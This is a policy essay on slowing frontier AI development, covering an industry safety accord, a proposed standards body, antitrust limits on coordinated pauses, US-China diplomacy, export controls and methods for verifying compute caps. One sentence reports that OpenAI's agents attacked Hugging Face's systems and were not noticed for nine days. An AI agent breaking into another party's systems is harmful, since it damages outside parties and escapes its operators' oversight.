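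The accord also does nothing to slow AI development, since a company could comply with all four layers and double its speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei's description is more accurate, because the companies have made a promise about their internal practices, which is useful if they keep it, but have not agreed to limit their pace.

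### A standards body without a government

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a permanent body to do this, and OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It isn't clear whether the White House accord will absorb it.

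Their model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes largely from the government. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but the draft executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support within the administration. Altman then told employees that the companies would have to create the body themselves.

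Unless the law required membership, a company that disliked a ruling could leave. Meta and xAI signed the accord but aren't among the three founders. Expulsion would be a serious penalty only if membership mattered to others, for example if insurers charged non-members more or the government bought AI only from members. Such policies could make the body useful even before Congress acted.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. White House control is a fair concern after the government's treatment of Anthropic, but a body outside that control can still depend on the companies that fund it. The best parts of the plan are common incident reports and certified auditors. Both would be more useful if people from outside the industry held most of the body's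 seats and published the results.

### Why competition law gets in the way

American companies that agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because it is an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

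The companies might lose even if a court weighed the benefits. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, private plaintiffs who can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

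European regulators have already punished rivals for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the carmakers hadn't fixed prices. Their agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause in AI might protect it, but a court needs some way to distinguish the two.

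The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop developing similar models. They all resume once they understand the danger and can meet agreed safety thresholds.

Companies that each decide for themselves whether to stop face little legal risk, because they have made no agreement, but none can count on the others to stop. A formal contract among them gives the most assurance but carries the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's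 products. The promises, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

The president's signature on an agreement among AI companies to slow down would not protect them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' price-fixing gave the companies no immunity. AI companies would therefore need formal authorization, not just informal support from the White House.

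The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance explaining which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect AI safety work. Guidance would be quick, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, offers a stronger defence to companies that join a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. But a court might doubt that a law for securing supplies covers an agreement to produce less.

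Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that makes every frontier developer stop at a specified threshold, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, but it is also the least likely to be enacted soon. Any narrower antitrust exemption should cover only the safety limit and expire unless the government renews it. Officials should attend the companies' meetings, and the companies should not discuss prices, customers or wages there. AI is already a concentrated industry, and a general exemption would let its leaders protect their position in the name of safety.

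### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf objects to the whole approach because he doesn't want the industry to police itself, though he accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks Amodei's concern is sincere. He argues that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and that each part of the plan happens to suit it. Anthropic could also revise a voluntary plan as soon as it became inconvenient. Karpf argues that commerce comes first, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

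Karpf also thinks the comparison with bank supervisors overlooks that banks accept them because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar enforcement, he expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

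One argument for voluntary action is that only the companies can act now. Trump opposes new federal legislation, Congress hasn't passed any, and Johnson told reporters that a consensus on it was "elusive". A developer can halt a training run immediately, while a law may come too late if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months. Voluntary evaluators also develop methods and experience that a future regulator will need.

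Karpf gives good reasons not to rely on voluntary pacing for long, but they don't justify companies racing until Congress acts. Companies can also make commercial sacrifices. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. The main danger is that a weak voluntary scheme becomes an excuse not to pass a law. Companies could show good faith by supporting a law that makes their promises compulsory and has an outside body set the limit.

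### What states have offered

An agreement among American companies would not bind developers in China. Stan reports that in late September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described Team Human, a new public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Britain has proposed a global pact. On September 22, its prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for companies to develop the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wants to help by working with companies to develop best practice that could later become formal standards, but it "is not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute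 recognises that risks now appear during development, before a model goes on sale.

Standards of this kind don't limit how fast AI may advance, so Britain's proposal wouldn't slow the race by itself. It could help most by providing a way to measure AI systems, because a limit is much easier to agree on if everyone accepts the test. The institute has three years' experience of testing frontier models, but China may not regard a close American ally as a neutral tester, so Chinese experts would need to help design the tests and repeat them.

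China says it favours international rules. In 2023 it joined the United States and Britain in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, from the same year, calls for people to keep AI under their control. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. None of these limits how capable a model may become. The initiative also objects to countries forming exclusive groups or using their hold on technology to obstruct others, and Beijing could easily see Amodei's second step, an agreement among democracies, as such a group.

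Governments can easily make public statements they don't mean, but China's aren't an obstacle to talks. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, want the United States to pursue safety both by itself and with others. The United States and China have also reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is sensible, but neither side can verify that the other is keeping to it.

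### A hotline for incidents

An incident hotline between the United States and China would help with a more immediate danger. If AI agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks and huge streams of AI-generated data could make leaders miscalculate in a crisis. A quick call to explain that a test had gone wrong, with technical details to help stop the intrusion, could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963 because messages had taken dangerously long to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

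A hotline between governments helps only if the caller knows what happened and the other side answers. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a government can't explain an incident that the company responsible hasn't noticed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

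A hotline sets no limit on AI development, so there is nothing to verify and no penalty for racing, but it could make a later agreement easier. Officials who have handled several small incidents together will know whom to call about a suspected violation and have some experience of whether their counterparts answer honestly.

### Cooperation and export controls

The United States is trying to keep advanced chips away from China, the country it would need to cooperate with on a slowdown. Anthropic supports this policy, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering the large advantage in computing power that American technology gives them. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, considers this compatible with slowing down. He argues that a lead gives American companies time to be careful, and he wants a coordinated slowdown that preserves it.

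The American lead in computing power makes it harder to agree on a limit, though, because each country has reason to reject the limit the other would prefer. If American developers had ten units of computing power and Chinese developers had one, a freeze at present levels would require China to agree to stay behind permanently. An equal cap of two units would require the United States to shut down four-fifths of its capacity while China doubled its own.

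Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign officials can't count from an American company's sales records. But the controls also let the United States offer to sell China more chips on condition that they contain monitoring features and go only to sites open to inspection. China would get computing power it can't easily make, and the United States would learn how China was using it. This looks more promising than asking China to accept limits and export controls at the same time, but it would work only if China couldn't soon make as many good chips itself, without inspection.

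A limit on the rate of progress might be easier to negotiate than a limit on chips, because the country that is behind wouldn't have to accept a permanently smaller stock of chips. Two countries could agree, for instance, that no new model may help build its successor until evaluators have studied it for 60 days. But inspectors would have to find out what each model was doing, which is harder than counting the chips in a building.

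### How anyone could verify an agreement

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Software can cross a border in seconds. Most verification proposals start with chips and data centres, which can't be moved that quickly.

A developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days to finish the training run of 10^26 operations described earlier. The chips, with their cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes use. Researchers can already find sites of this size from satellite photographs, building permits and power connections.

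Inspectors would next need to know where the chips are. A trusted server could send a chip a signed message, and the time the reply took would limit how far away the chip could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for customers that could show which country a chip was in. An agreement would have to make such checks compulsory and cover other manufacturers too.

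Chips that have already gone missing are a harder problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were gathered in one place and performed like H100s, they could handle almost five runs of the size above at once. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but the estimate suggests how incomplete a register of chips would be.

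Even a complete register of chips wouldn't show what they were being used for. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and satellite photographs can't distinguish the two. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of how it had trained each model. Inspectors would take a random sample of fingerprints, check that they matched the records and rerun small parts of the training.

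Sampling chips could work well at a declared site. If 5% of the chips were running a banned job, checking 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspectors wouldn't need to see a whole model, which would reduce the risk of leaking secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. But the method depends on hardware that owners can't tamper with and on finding every large site.

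Countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. No comparable inspectors visit AI data centres. The nearest equivalent is METR's team at Anthropic, but Anthropic invited that team and can send it away.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI itself might help to monitor an agreement by reading more logs than any team of inspectors could. Both sides would have to trust that AI, which is difficult when the agreement exists because people can't yet be sure that AI systems are trustworthy. Reports from staff could provide a cheaper check. A secret project needs skilled people, and an agreement could protect and reward anyone who reported one.

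### Whether computing power is still worth counting

Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the project in the example would need about 3,600 chips instead of 29,000, and 5 megawatts instead of 40. Many ordinary data centres use more power than that, so the project would no longer stand out.

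A series of small improvements could bring this about without any single breakthrough. If they saved 6% of the computation each month, the total would fall by more than half in a year. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing each improvement, which might change only a few lines of code. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the American state threshold.

A fixed cap would therefore become looser every year. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower it as methods improved. If they had to halve it every eight months, it would be about 180 times lower after five years. Matching the capability of a training run that had cost $140 million would then cost under $800,000, even if chips got no cheaper, and thousands of organisations could afford it.

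Computing power is still worth limiting in the meantime. Developers find more efficient methods by running experiments, and both the experiments and the AI agents that increasingly run them need chips. A cap on a company's total computing power for AI research would limit both, whereas a cap on only the largest training run would still allow thousands of smaller experiments. Inspectors could also test finished models to catch advances that needed surprisingly little computation. But the parties would have to agree on the cap while the important projects were still large enough to find.
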